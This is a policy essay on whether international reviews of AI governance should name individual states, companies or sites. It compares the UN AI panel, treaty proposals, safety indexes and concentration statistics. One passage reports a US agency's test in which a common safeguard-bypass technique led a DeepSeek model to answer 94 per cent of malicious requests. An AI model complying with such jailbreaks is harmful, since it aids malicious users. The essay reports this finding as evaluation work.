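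Agreed standards matter more when reviewers reach their own conclusions. ICAO's auditors can report that a country lacks trained inspectors because its government has already accepted that it needs them. Human rights reviews can use vaguer standards partly because each recommendation is only one government's opinion. An official finding that a pledge is too small would be more than one government's opinion, and it would have no agreed standard behind it unless governments first agreed on how much each country should pledge.

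A right of reply is a small burden on reviewers. ICAO lets governments comment on a report before it becomes final and describe what they have since fixed, and the human rights review lets them respond formally to every recommendation. But the reply has to stay separate from the finding. In Doing Business, the danger came from private pressure to change the result. If a government thinks its score is wrong, reviewers should publish the objection and explain any correction.

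Gradual publication probably helped ICAO overcome early resistance, although the threat to airlines' routes may have helped more. Gradual publication is also slow and can stall at a low level of detail, as happened with the one-page charts. ICAO's members prevented a complete stall by setting a deadline in advance and agreeing to name those who missed it. A climate body could do the same with its national reviews, for example by sharing full findings among governments in one round and publishing them in the next.

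None of these features would have saved the World Bank's ranking. ICAO's auditors also work for an organization run by the governments they audit, so dependence on member states can't fully explain what went wrong at the Bank. The Bank also published a single rank that leaders could boast about, gave credit for rules on paper, and had few safeguards against its managers interfering with the data. Reviewers who want to publish country scores would need to protect the people calculating them from the people negotiating with governments. Leaving out the rank would reduce the need for that protection.

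## Who is named in AI assessments and treaty proposals today

International experts now review AI every year, but they assess the technology and its effects rather than how well each government controls it. They name states mainly as places where companies build AI or people use it. Among other organizations, a non-profit grades companies, a university ranks countries and a US agency tests Chinese models. None of them compares governments' pledges on AI safety with their progress towards meeting them, because governments have made few commitments precise enough to check. Some treaty proposals would create such commitments, and one would let an international body judge which states had kept them.

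### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published an interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, whose stated aim was "a science-based understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarizes research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, but it doesn't recommend policies.

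The International AI Safety Report names companies and models freely, since much of the research concerns particular systems. The 2026 edition counts 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of frontier AI during 2025. It also names the EU and China when describing new rules. These are named descriptions on the ladder of specificity, but they are limited to what governments have written down. For example, the report covers China's safety framework but not whether officials enforce it.

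### Why the UN panel can name states but doesn't review them

In August 2025 governments created two UN bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and writes a yearly report, which it presents at a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is close to the wording for the Paris stocktake. But the resolution has no equivalent of the stocktake's phrase "no individual Party focus", so the panel is free to name a state.

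The panel's job under the resolution is to synthesize existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, not to review states. If nobody has studied whether a government enforces its AI rules, the panel has nothing to synthesize. It must also leave out military AI, so it couldn't give a full account of any state's conduct even if the research existed.

Unlike in the political phase of the stocktake, governments can't veto the panel's sentences. Its members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality. The United States and China have two each. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, released in July 2026, the members describe the text as their "broad consensus" and don't expect everyone on the panel to endorse every point.

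### Whom the panel named

| Subject in the first report | Whom the panel named |
|---|---|
| Where companies build AI | The US and China, for their shares of computing power and leading models |
| The supply chain for AI chips | ASML, TSMC and Nvidia, for their market positions |
| AI that finds flaws in software | Anthropic, for its Mythos model |
| A 14-year-old's suicide after conversations with a chatbot | Nobody; the company is missing |
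| Phone calls in the cloned voice of a head of state, urging people not to vote | Nobody; the country is missing too |
| A court's annulment of a presidential election after digital interference | Romania, in a footnote |
| A study of media control and AI answers in 37 countries | None of the 37 |

The panel named states and companies more readily when describing their size or market position than when describing harm. Mythos is an exception, because it appears in a passage on dangerous capabilities. The panel doesn't explain these choices. Families were suing chatbot companies at the time, which is a good reason for caution about the suicide case. The benefit of leaving out the country in the phone-call case is less clear. The calls imitated President Biden's voice and went to New Hampshire voters in January 2024, and American regulators publicly fined the man behind them.

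The panel comes closest to judging governments when it writes about groups of them. It says most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Citing UN trade officials, it adds that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. The first is a group finding, and the second is a count that doesn't name the countries. Voters in a rich country can't learn from either whether their own country is able to assess the models they use.

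A later report could be more specific. The panel plans a shorter brief on the tools governments and companies use to govern AI, and on how to evaluate them. It has counted more than 40 types of tool, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found that they rarely include measures of their real-world effects. If researchers start to measure those effects, they will probably do it country by country, and the panel would then have to decide whether to name those countries in its own reports.

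### What governments did with the report

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, then wrote a summary. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, has an entry for the summary that lists four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise and risks, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The entry names no state under any of the four.

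These conclusions are weaker than the stocktake's collective finding. The co-chairs in Geneva had no shared goal against which to measure governments' progress, so they could only report governments' views.

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that in consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A stocktake designed around governments' priorities might therefore pay more attention to who lacks chips and skills than to who releases untested models.

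The panel's two co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, have also kept to a narrow role. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations, arguing that recommendations would politicize the panel's evidence.

Despite this restraint, the United States objected to the panel after the UN General Assembly had adopted the 2025 resolution without a vote. According to the Inquirer, the American representative said the US would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence. The panel had made no finding about US conduct, and neither had the Paris stocktake, which the US also distrusted. The US still sent officials to Geneva, though only at working level.

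Governments can change these arrangements soon. The second Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs will consult governments to find "common understandings on priority areas". The General Assembly can then use its next review of the UN's digital compact to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue.

### Names for praise, none for criticism

Some reports name the states they praise but not the ones they criticize. The World Internet Conference, an organization based in Beijing, brought together Chinese and foreign experts for *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The report credits the United States, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and China by name for their guidelines and initiatives, but attributes export controls and "technological blockades" only to "some countries". A footnote to the same passage cites an article on how new export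 rules would undermine American leadership in AI, so most readers will infer that the passage refers to the United States.

UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, publishes reviews of individual countries using its Readiness Assessment Methodology, which the conference's experts list among the UN's tools. Each report names the country and makes recommendations. Governments volunteer for these reviews, which cover laws, skills, infrastructure and ethics. The reviews show that a UN agency can advise a named government on AI when that government has asked for it. They are much weaker evidence that a state hosting frontier developers would accept an assessment of how it supervises them.

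### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on dangerous AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, a report card on the leading developers. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies in six areas, including how they assess risks, what they disclose and how they plan to keep control of AI more capable than people. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+. The three Chinese companies were all in the bottom half.

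FLI gave a reason not to read this as a finding about China. In its July 2025 edition, it cautioned that it was grading companies on self-regulation and openness, which are less established in Chinese business culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI by law. A company may publish no safety policy of its own because officials have told it what to do, and its grade would then be low even if the state supervised it closely.

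Conversely, a company with a good grade may have adopted all its safeguards voluntarily, in a country that requires none of them. If the company dropped them, the government would have no rule to enforce.

### Ranks for countries

Stanford University's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* ranks countries by the strength of their AI sector. The version released in November 2024 used 42 indicators to rank 36 countries, with the US first and China second. The indicators include research papers, private investment, new models and computing infrastructure. Users can change the indicators' weights, as they can with some climate scores.

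One group of indicators, called "responsible AI", largely counts conference papers on subjects such as fairness, privacy and security. A country can therefore raise its score by publishing safety research, even if its companies don't apply it. The tool also gives points for AI laws, whether or not anyone enforces them.

A ranking of governance would be closer to what a treaty body needs. Researchers led by Zeng Yi, who also co-led the World Internet Conference report, publish the AI Governance International Evaluation Index, which covers countries' laws and institutions for AI. But it also scores how developed each country's AI is, so the total still doesn't measure governance alone.

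### One government's tests of another country's models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for capability and security. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American models. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

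This safety finding is more useful than a national rank because it concerns something a developer can fix. But it is about models, and is weak evidence about the Chinese state. The models that did better in the tests came from the US, which has weaker national rules on testing than China. China has rules on safety assessment, though they deal largely with content. The US executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary scheme, in which developers give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, according to Tanner and colleagues.

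The other difficulty is that the tester is a competitor. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the DeepSeek results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The figures may still be right, and other researchers can repeat many of the tests because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. But a Chinese official can dismiss the evaluation as advertising.

If American and Chinese testers ran the same tests on both countries' models and published everything, neither government could easily blame the method for a poor result. CAISI already has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In July 2026 a Chinese state research academy called on organizations worldwide to pool their tests and expertise. But each government might hesitate to give the other's experts access to its best unreleased models.

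### A strong AI sector can be badly supervised

The imagined rule discussed earlier requires independent testers to examine every frontier model before release. In the invented state of Calder, companies release 20 frontier models in a year and testers examine 12. In Tavia, also invented, companies release five and testers examine them all.

A capability ranking would put Calder first because it has more models, money and researchers, but a finding on testing would put it second, with 60 per cent against Tavia's 100. A country's rank on one doesn't predict its rank on the other. Calder would have broken the agreement even if its companies had excellent grades from FLI and did well in CAISI's tests because their eight untested models happened to be safe.

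A body judging Calder's conduct would need a duty that Calder had accepted, a list of the models that duty covered, and evidence of what Calder's officials did about the eight models that nobody tested. No current ranking provides any of these, and the treaty proposals differ mainly in which ones they would supply.

### Three proposals

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose that an international body certify states. Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) that auditors examine developers. In November 2026, the British government announced a "Manchester Compact" that it wants countries to agree on.

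| Proposal | Who would issue a finding | About whom | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | A new International AI Organization | A state's oversight of civilian AI | Limits on trade with uncertified states |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | An international network of AI safety institutes | Developers' models, security and governance | A pause in development |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed |

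### Certifying states

Trager and colleagues start from the idea that governments already have the power to license companies and punish them, so a new international body doesn't need to do either. States would first agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI. Each would write them into its own law and appoint a regulator. The international body would then check whether each state's system met the standards, and certify it or refuse.

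Other states would enforce certification by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and they could also stop exporting specialized chips to those states. Trager and colleagues suggest making both measures a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk its own certificate. They borrow parts of the design from aviation audits and the Financial Action Task Force, but governments would restrict trade themselves instead of relying on airlines or banks to respond.

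The organization would judge Calder's government, not its companies. If eight developers had skipped the tests and Calder's regulator had fined them and withdrawn the models, Calder might keep its certificate. If the regulator had done nothing, Calder could lose it even though all eight models were harmless.

A certificate is a country score with only two grades, so the organization would have to publish its reasons separately. Because so much trade would depend on the certificate, a government close to the passing threshold would have strong reason to pressure the assessors, as happened at the World Bank.

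Trager and colleagues leave the standards themselves for governments to negotiate. An early choice would be which models to cover. Most proposals use the amount of computation that goes into training a model, because regulators can measure it. Scholefield and colleagues compare the thresholds in several of them, in numbers of operations:

- 10²¹ in a proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil
- 10²³ in a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge
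- 10²⁴ in the certification scheme
- 10²⁵ in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI

The highest proposed threshold for training computation is 10,000 times the lowest. At the lowest threshold, many more states would host models covered by the rules and would need a regulator to supervise them. The threshold would also have to change over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers cited in the review, think governments may have to revise it every couple of months. A state could therefore fall out of compliance even if its companies changed nothing.

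### Nuclear inspectors already name states

Climate negotiators treat country-specific findings as sensitive, but some security treaties depend on them. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) look for lessons for AI in five such agreements. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit a state's nuclear sites and report to a board of 35 countries. If the board thinks the state has broken its obligations, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

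An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, inspectors found that Iran had violated its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors' reports showed that Iran was still complying at first. The inspectors could establish the facts about a named state, but they could not control how other governments responded.

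The treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors, and its members failed to detect a secret Soviet programme until defectors revealed it. The US once rejected a method of verifying compliance because it feared exposing companies' proprietary information. AI developers would probably raise the same objection, since an inspector who can check a model's safeguards may also learn how the developer built it. Wasil and colleagues expect states to accept more transparency as they take the risks more seriously.

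### Pausing a developer

Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, a developer that wanted to train a model above the threshold would face audits of the model, the company's protection against theft and misuse, and how the company makes decisions about risk. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, they could halt development.

A finding of this kind has to be strong enough to justify stopping a very expensive project, and the tests may not support it. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom the review cites, points out that a model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. Righetti would first decide what result would convince the public, then design a test that could provide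 it, such as a trial of whether untrained people could do the work with the model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models are safe before continuing.

The choice affects who is named. If the institutes must prove danger, they will probably issue few findings, each about one company and one model. If developers must prove safety, every company without an adequate case will have a public or private finding against it.

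All three audits concern developers. If the institutes ordered a company in Calder to stop and it carried on, they would need a separate finding on whether Calder's government had enforced the order. Companies in a state that supports the treaty might comply without such a finding, but it would matter more than any of the audits in a state that wanted its developers to win a race.

### The Manchester Compact

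The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November 2026 for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek this agreement. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

Governments have yet to negotiate the text, so "independent checks" could still mean several things. Auditors might check companies and report to the government that hosts them, or an international team might check those governments and publish the results. Only the second arrangement would produce findings about states.

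Publishing incident counts by country could also discourage disclosure. Suppose Calder reports 11 serious incidents in a year and Tavia reports none. Tavia may have safer models, or its companies may be hiding their failures. If the G20 published only the counts, Calder would look worse for having been honest, and its officials might report less the next year. Independent checkers could prevent this by testing how well each state finds and records incidents and publishing the results beside the counts.

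## What changes when a few states host nearly all frontier AI

Every country emits greenhouse gases, so readers can learn little about any one of them from a world total. Frontier AI comes from so few countries that a combined figure can nearly amount to a figure for one, and if that country left an agreement, the others would struggle to make up for its absence. Host states, which have jurisdiction over the companies that develop frontier AI or the data centres used to develop it, could therefore do more damage to a review than any single emitter could do to the Paris stocktake, but reviewers also have more to gain from examining them.

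### Where the developers and the chips are

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of AI models into one scale. It finds that US developers have built every model at the frontier of that scale since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind under both the US and the UK, so the UK arguably hosts frontier AI too.

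A looser definition brings in more countries. Epoch AI attributes over half of all known large-scale models to the US and a quarter to China, and counts 45 from the EU and 42 from the UK. But most of these needed far less computation than the leading models. A dashboard by Poleg, built on Epoch's database of notable models, shows that the US and China account for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models.

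The chips are slightly more spread out than the developers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, largely from customs records, that 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing capacity, or compute, since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share may still be rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news story about the same data, puts it at 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. The story also describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington, which looks like a mistake, so the figure needs some caution. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many of its chips are slower.

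Other countries host very little AI compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that all the publicly reported major AI data centres in Europe combined have less compute than one site that Amazon and Anthropic use in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major site in operation.

The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026), using an earlier Epoch dataset on large computing clusters, treats China's numbers as lower bounds because the data cover only verified systems and China discloses little. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought compute equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all compute in China.

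### Headquarters or data centre?

A company can have its headquarters in one country and train its models in another. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a supercomputer's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of them remotely. Suppose a developer from Calder, the invented state with many AI companies, trains a model in a data centre in Tavia. A review based on where companies have their headquarters would attribute the model to Calder, while one based on where the chips are would attribute it to Tavia.

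Each government may have only partial control. Calder can require the company to have its models tested, but Calder's inspectors can't enter a building in Tavia without permission. Tavia can inspect the building but may know nothing about the model. An agreement could make Calder responsible for how the company tests its models, and Tavia responsible for knowing which large training runs take place on its territory. Without a division like this, each government could say the other was responsible.

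Compute is also only a rough guide to frontier development. Epoch AI points out that the top frontier developers don't use much of the world's AI compute. A country could fill its data centres with chips that run shopping recommendations and customer service, yet host no frontier development.

Even with these reservations, AI is far more concentrated than emissions. The emission shares below are European Commission data, as reported in Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026).

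| Measure | United States | China | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models since 2023, by developer's country | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| AI compute added since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | about 82% |
| Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 | 11.1% | 29.5% | 40.6% |

According to the European Commission's *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026), the six largest emitters, counting the EU as one, produce 62 per cent of the world's emissions. The US alone has more than 62 per cent of the world's AI compute.

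### How much can a total hide?

Statistical offices have a similar problem when they publish sales figures for an industry with only a few firms. A firm can subtract its own sales from the total and learn a good deal about its competitors' sales. Statisticians therefore use sensitivity rules to decide which totals are too revealing to publish (described in sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a European handbook).

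One of them, the p-percent rule, compares the largest contribution with what remains after subtracting the two largest from the total. If T is the total, x₁ the largest contribution and x₂ the next largest, the total is unsafe to publish when

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The office chooses p. A higher value protects contributors more strictly.

Suppose the members of an AI agreement publish only that they had 100 serious incidents in a year. Calder had 75, Tavia 15 and all the other states together 10. Tavia's officials know about their own 15, so they can work out that Calder had at most 85. That is 10, or 13 per cent, above Calder's true figure. With p set at 15, the total would be unsafe to publish.

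The same calculation works with real shares if we assume that whatever the reviewers add up is distributed among states in the same proportions. The table shows how closely China could estimate the American figure for AI, and how closely the United States could estimate the Chinese figure for emissions.

| Distribution | Largest | Next largest | All others | Error in the estimate of the largest |
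|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder and Tavia | 75 | 15 | 10 | 13% |
| AI computing clusters, May 2025 | US, about 75 | China, 15 | about 10 | 13% |
| AI compute added since 2022 | US, 72 | China, about 10 | about 18 | 25% |
| Greenhouse gas emissions, 2025 | China, 29.5 | US, 11.1 | 59.4 | 201% |

Epoch AI's May 2025 shares happen to match the invented ones. The later figures come from different data, which probably explains some of the change. If the US share really was 78 per cent in the first half of 2026 and China's was still about 10 per cent, the error would be 15 per cent.

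The US could conclude from an emissions total only that China's figure was less than three times its true value. China could estimate the American figure to within about a quarter from a comparable total for AI. Officials could usually get closer, since they would have some idea of what the smaller states contribute.

A collective total reveals more about some states than others. Calder can subtract its own 75 incidents from the total, but this shows only that Tavia had at most 25, which is 67 per cent above the true figure. If incidents were split in proportion to compute shares since 2022, the American estimate of China's figure could be 180 per cent too high. China would therefore learn much more about the US from a collective total than the US would learn about China.

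The agreement's rules could make a total even more revealing. If it covered only models at the very top of Epoch's scale, all of them would come from American developers, and the collective finding would be a finding about the US. If it covered every large-scale model, the US would have just over half and China a quarter, so China's estimate of the US figure could be off by almost 50 per cent. Negotiators who argue about which models to include are also deciding, perhaps without noticing, how much the total will reveal about individual countries.

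Percentages don't solve the problem, because developers announce most of their important models. If reviewers publish that 80 per cent of 25 new frontier models went through independent testing, anyone can work out that five did not, and Tavia can subtract its own to find how many came from other countries.

A distribution that leaves out names offers little anonymity when only a few states host nearly all frontier AI. In the invented methane agreement, reviewers could report that three of 50 Parties would miss their pledges by more than half, and readers would have to guess which three. If reviewers under an AI agreement reported that one state had released eight untested frontier models, there might be only two states it could be.

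The p-percent rule applies to totals, so it can't measure how much a qualitative judgement reveals. If the reviewers wrote that "the testing of frontier models is not yet adequate", Tavia would have no total to subtract from. Most readers would still suspect Calder, but Calder's government could say the sentence referred to somebody else. Reviewers who want to protect the largest host can therefore use general language or very broad ranges, but they would then lose the main advantage of a collective finding under the Paris Agreement, which is that it can quantify how far short the world is.

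Counting states instead of models or incidents creates the opposite danger. In an agreement with 100 members, 97 might have no frontier developers and so nothing to comply with. If two of the other three complied fully, the reported compliance rate would be 99 per cent, even if the third had left most of the world's frontier models untested.

### What a departure would cost

Suppose a state contributes a share s of the total effort under an agreement, then leaves and stops contributing. The other members contribute the remaining 1 − s, so they have to raise their own effort by s/(1 − s) to restore the old total. When Norland, with 12 per cent of the pledged cuts, left the invented methane agreement, the others would have had to cut about 14 per cent more than they had promised to make up for the loss.

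The table assumes that each state's effort matches its share of emissions or compute.

| State that leaves | Its share | Extra effort needed from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| A small state | 1% | 1% |
| China, by AI compute | about 10% | 11% |
| United States, by emissions | 11.1% | 12% |
| China, by emissions | 29.5% | 42% |
| A state with half the total | 50% | 100% |
| United States, by AI compute | 72% | 257% |
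| Calder | 75% | 300% |

The extra effort required of the remaining states rises faster than the departing state's share, because a larger state leaves a bigger gap and fewer others to fill it. The extra effort triples if that share is three quarters of the total instead of half.

For AI, even these numbers may be too optimistic. A tonne of methane does the same damage wherever it comes from, so another country can make up for Norland's missing cuts. But testers in Tavia can't make up for Calder's untested models by testing Tavia's own models four times as thoroughly. Unless Calder's developers cooperated, Tavia's testers could examine Calder's models only after release, when a dangerous one might already be in use.

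But effort may not fall to zero when a state leaves. Calder's developers might keep testing their models because customers expect it or because Calder's own laws require it. If they kept up half their previous effort, the others would still need to raise theirs by 150 per cent, instead of 300.

### When naming is worth the risk

The cost of a departure matters to the choice of findings only if naming a state makes it more likely to leave. Let q be the probability that a named state leaves because of the finding. If it stays, suppose it raises its effort by a fraction r. The expected change in total effort is then

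s[(1 − q)r − q]

The first term in the brackets is the gain if the state stays, and the second is the loss if it leaves. Because s multiplies both, a larger state makes the expected gain or loss larger but doesn't change whether it is a gain or a loss. If naming a state with 1 per cent of the effort has a good expected result, so does naming one with 75 per cent, as long as q and r are the same.

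| Share s | Chance of leaving q | Extra effort r | Expected change in total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 20% | +0.08% |
| 75% | 10% | 20% | +6% |
| 1% | 20% | 20% | −0.04% |
| 75% | 20% | 20% | −3% |

The result is positive whenever r is greater than q/(1 − q). A 5 per cent chance that the state leaves is worth taking if the state would do at least 5.3 per cent more if it stayed. At a 10 per cent chance it would have to do 11 per cent more, and at a 50 per cent chance it would have to do twice as much.

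These calculations make strong assumptions: that each state's effort is worth the same per unit, that nobody else reacts to what the named state does, and that everyone cares only about the average outcome. Governments may reasonably reject the last assumption. They might find a 10 per cent chance of losing three quarters of the world's testing unacceptable even if the average outcome were slightly positive, because they get only one attempt and couldn't offset a bad result with good ones elsewhere. With 50 small states, the gains and losses would tend to even out.

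It is also easy to overestimate q, which should include only departures that the finding causes. A state that would leave under either kind of review does not count, and the United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice without being named in a stocktake.

Size could still change the answer through q or r. A dominant host has less to fear from leaving, because other states need its chips and models more than it needs their approval. That would raise q. Its officials may ignore foreign criticism, which would lower r. But a large host also has more journalists, researchers and rival companies who can use a finding, which might raise r. There is too little evidence on how large powers respond to being named to say which effect is strongest.

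### If one rival leaves, does the other follow?

The most doubtful assumption for AI is that nobody else reacts. A government that makes its developers wait for safety tests may be unwilling to continue if its main rival stops.

Suppose that naming China creates a 10 per cent chance that it leaves the agreement, and that the US would follow. Based on compute shares since 2022, the agreement would lose 82 per cent of its total effort if China left, instead of the 10 per cent it would lose if China left alone. Naming China would then be worthwhile only if it led China to raise its own effort by at least 91 per cent, compared with 11 per cent if the US stayed. If naming the US carried the same risk and China would follow it out, the US would need to raise its effort by only 13 per cent, because it accounts for most of the effort the agreement could lose.

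So the riskiest state to name might be the smaller of two rivals. This is a fairly extreme case, because it assumes that each would certainly leave if the other did. But it suggests that negotiators should worry at least as much about how governments will react to one another's departure as about their size.

A country-specific finding could also reassure rivals. If a trusted reviewer found that China was testing its models properly, American officials would have one less reason to relax their own rules, and a good finding about the US could reassure Chinese officials in the same way. The formula leaves out this benefit, which could be large because fear of a rival is one of the main reasons a government might cut corners.

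### What hosts can do to a review

Host states have strong means of resisting findings. If the agreement requires consensus, they can block a finding, as any member could. They can also decline to join, and an agreement on frontier AI without any major host would have little to review.

A host could also retaliate. US export controls already influence which countries get advanced chips, and many governments and companies elsewhere depend on American chips, data centres and models. A reviewer from one of those countries might hesitate to sign a harsh report on the US, even without a threat. In the climate talks, large emitters have influence over poorer states through aid and trade, but no country can cut off another's access to what is being reviewed.

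Defenders of collective findings can use this to argue that an AI review should be even more cautious than the Paris stocktake, because a mild review that includes both large host states would be safer than a more precise one without them.

The gentle process would put the least pressure on the states where pressure can achieve the most. If the US raised its effort by 10 per cent, total effort would rise by 7.2 per cent. All the other states together would have to raise theirs by about 26 per cent to have the same effect. A call for everyone to contribute "in a nationally determined manner" makes some sense for climate, because almost every country has emissions to cut, but much less for a duty to test frontier models, because most countries have no such models to test.

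Concentration also makes detailed reviews more practical. The individual climate reviews are running years behind schedule because reviewers have 194 Parties to cover. A body reviewing only two or three host states could send its best experts to each one, give the government plenty of time to reply and still publish every year. Annual publication matters because a five-year-old finding would describe AI models that nobody uses any more.

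### What rivals might want to know

Climate negotiators mostly ask for findings about other countries in order to make those countries contribute more. Rivals in AI would have a more immediate use for such findings. In Epoch's figures, the smallest gap between the leading American and Chinese models was four months. If an American government ordered developers to hold back new models for three months of testing, the delay could use up most of a lead that size, so the government would want evidence that Chinese developers were waiting too.

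A collective finding would not give it that evidence. If the finding showed that a tenth of frontier models had gone untested, American officials would know how many of those were American but could only estimate China's number within a wide range. They would have more to gain than Chinese officials from separate figures for each country.

Both governments presumably have spies who try to find out what the other's developers are doing. But a government can't easily publish what its spies tell it, and other countries have reason to distrust what it does publish. Each government could show its own companies and legislature a finding by inspectors both had accepted. Nuclear inspectors already make this kind of finding about named states.

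Each host would probably prefer to receive full information about its rival and give none about itself. The obvious bargain is to exchange findings, with the same questions for both states and publication on the same day. Two states could agree to this much more easily than 194 could, although either could still back out if its own draft turned out badly.

Other countries might object that the rivals had written the review to suit themselves, asking many questions about each other's secrecy and few about harm to anyone else. These countries could reasonably demand a say in the questions, because their citizens use the same models.

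Naming only China and the US in a review would also look like singling them out. The agreement could instead set a threshold, such as the amount of compute used to train a model, and review every state that crossed it. That might mean only two or three states at first, but the group could grow fairly quickly. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, the US and the United Arab Emirates are the most attractive places to build a data centre, mainly because projects there move fast. A one-year delay would drop the US to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. With a threshold, governments wouldn't have to renegotiate the list every time a new host appeared.

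### Companies as the unit of review

Reviewers could avoid some of these difficulties by publishing findings about companies, which are few enough to make this practical. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

These five are not the same group as the companies that develop frontier AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use to train or run their models. A review would therefore need to decide which company answers for what. The owner of a data centre could answer for its physical security and for knowing who rents large amounts of compute, while the developer would answer for testing the model.

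Some of the necessary data is already public. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes estimates, updated in September 2026, of how much compute the leading developers rent or use. Official reviewers could ask the companies for exact figures and check them against records from the data centres.

A government can respond more easily to a finding about one of its companies than to one about the country itself. Calder's ministers might feel obliged to defend Calder against foreign reviewers, but they could join the reviewers in criticizing a Calder company and order that company to improve. The company would also know exactly which model or practice to fix.

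This gives the state little protection, however. It is well known where OpenAI and Huawei are based, so the press would soon present a report that named seven American companies and one Chinese company as a comparison of the two countries, whatever its title. Naming only companies could also understate a government's responsibility. If a developer skipped its tests because Calder's regulator had said they weren't needed, a finding about the company alone would blame the wrong party.

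Findings about states can also reveal companies' confidential information. Suppose Tavia has two frontier developers, and reviewers publish the companies' combined training compute. Each company could then subtract its own figure to get its competitor's exact figure. Statisticians devised the p-percent rule for cases like this. To protect commercial secrets, an agreement could have reviewers publish whether each company had met its duties but keep figures such as compute confidential.

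### Sites as the unit of review

Inspectors could also review individual data centres, which are hard to hide, stay in one place and need enormous amounts of power. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) draws on Epoch's data and reports that more than 60 very large AI data centres were operating or under construction worldwide in July 2026, only three of them in China. Together, the 60-plus centres represented about 27 per cent of deployed AI compute.

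A team of inspectors could manage sixty sites, but most AI compute would lie outside them. Reviewing every data centre would be unrealistic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the US alone, more than ten times as many as in any other country, and most of them presumably have nothing to do with frontier AI. A threshold based on a site's compute would limit the number of sites to review, though a developer could try to stay below it by splitting a training run among several smaller sites.

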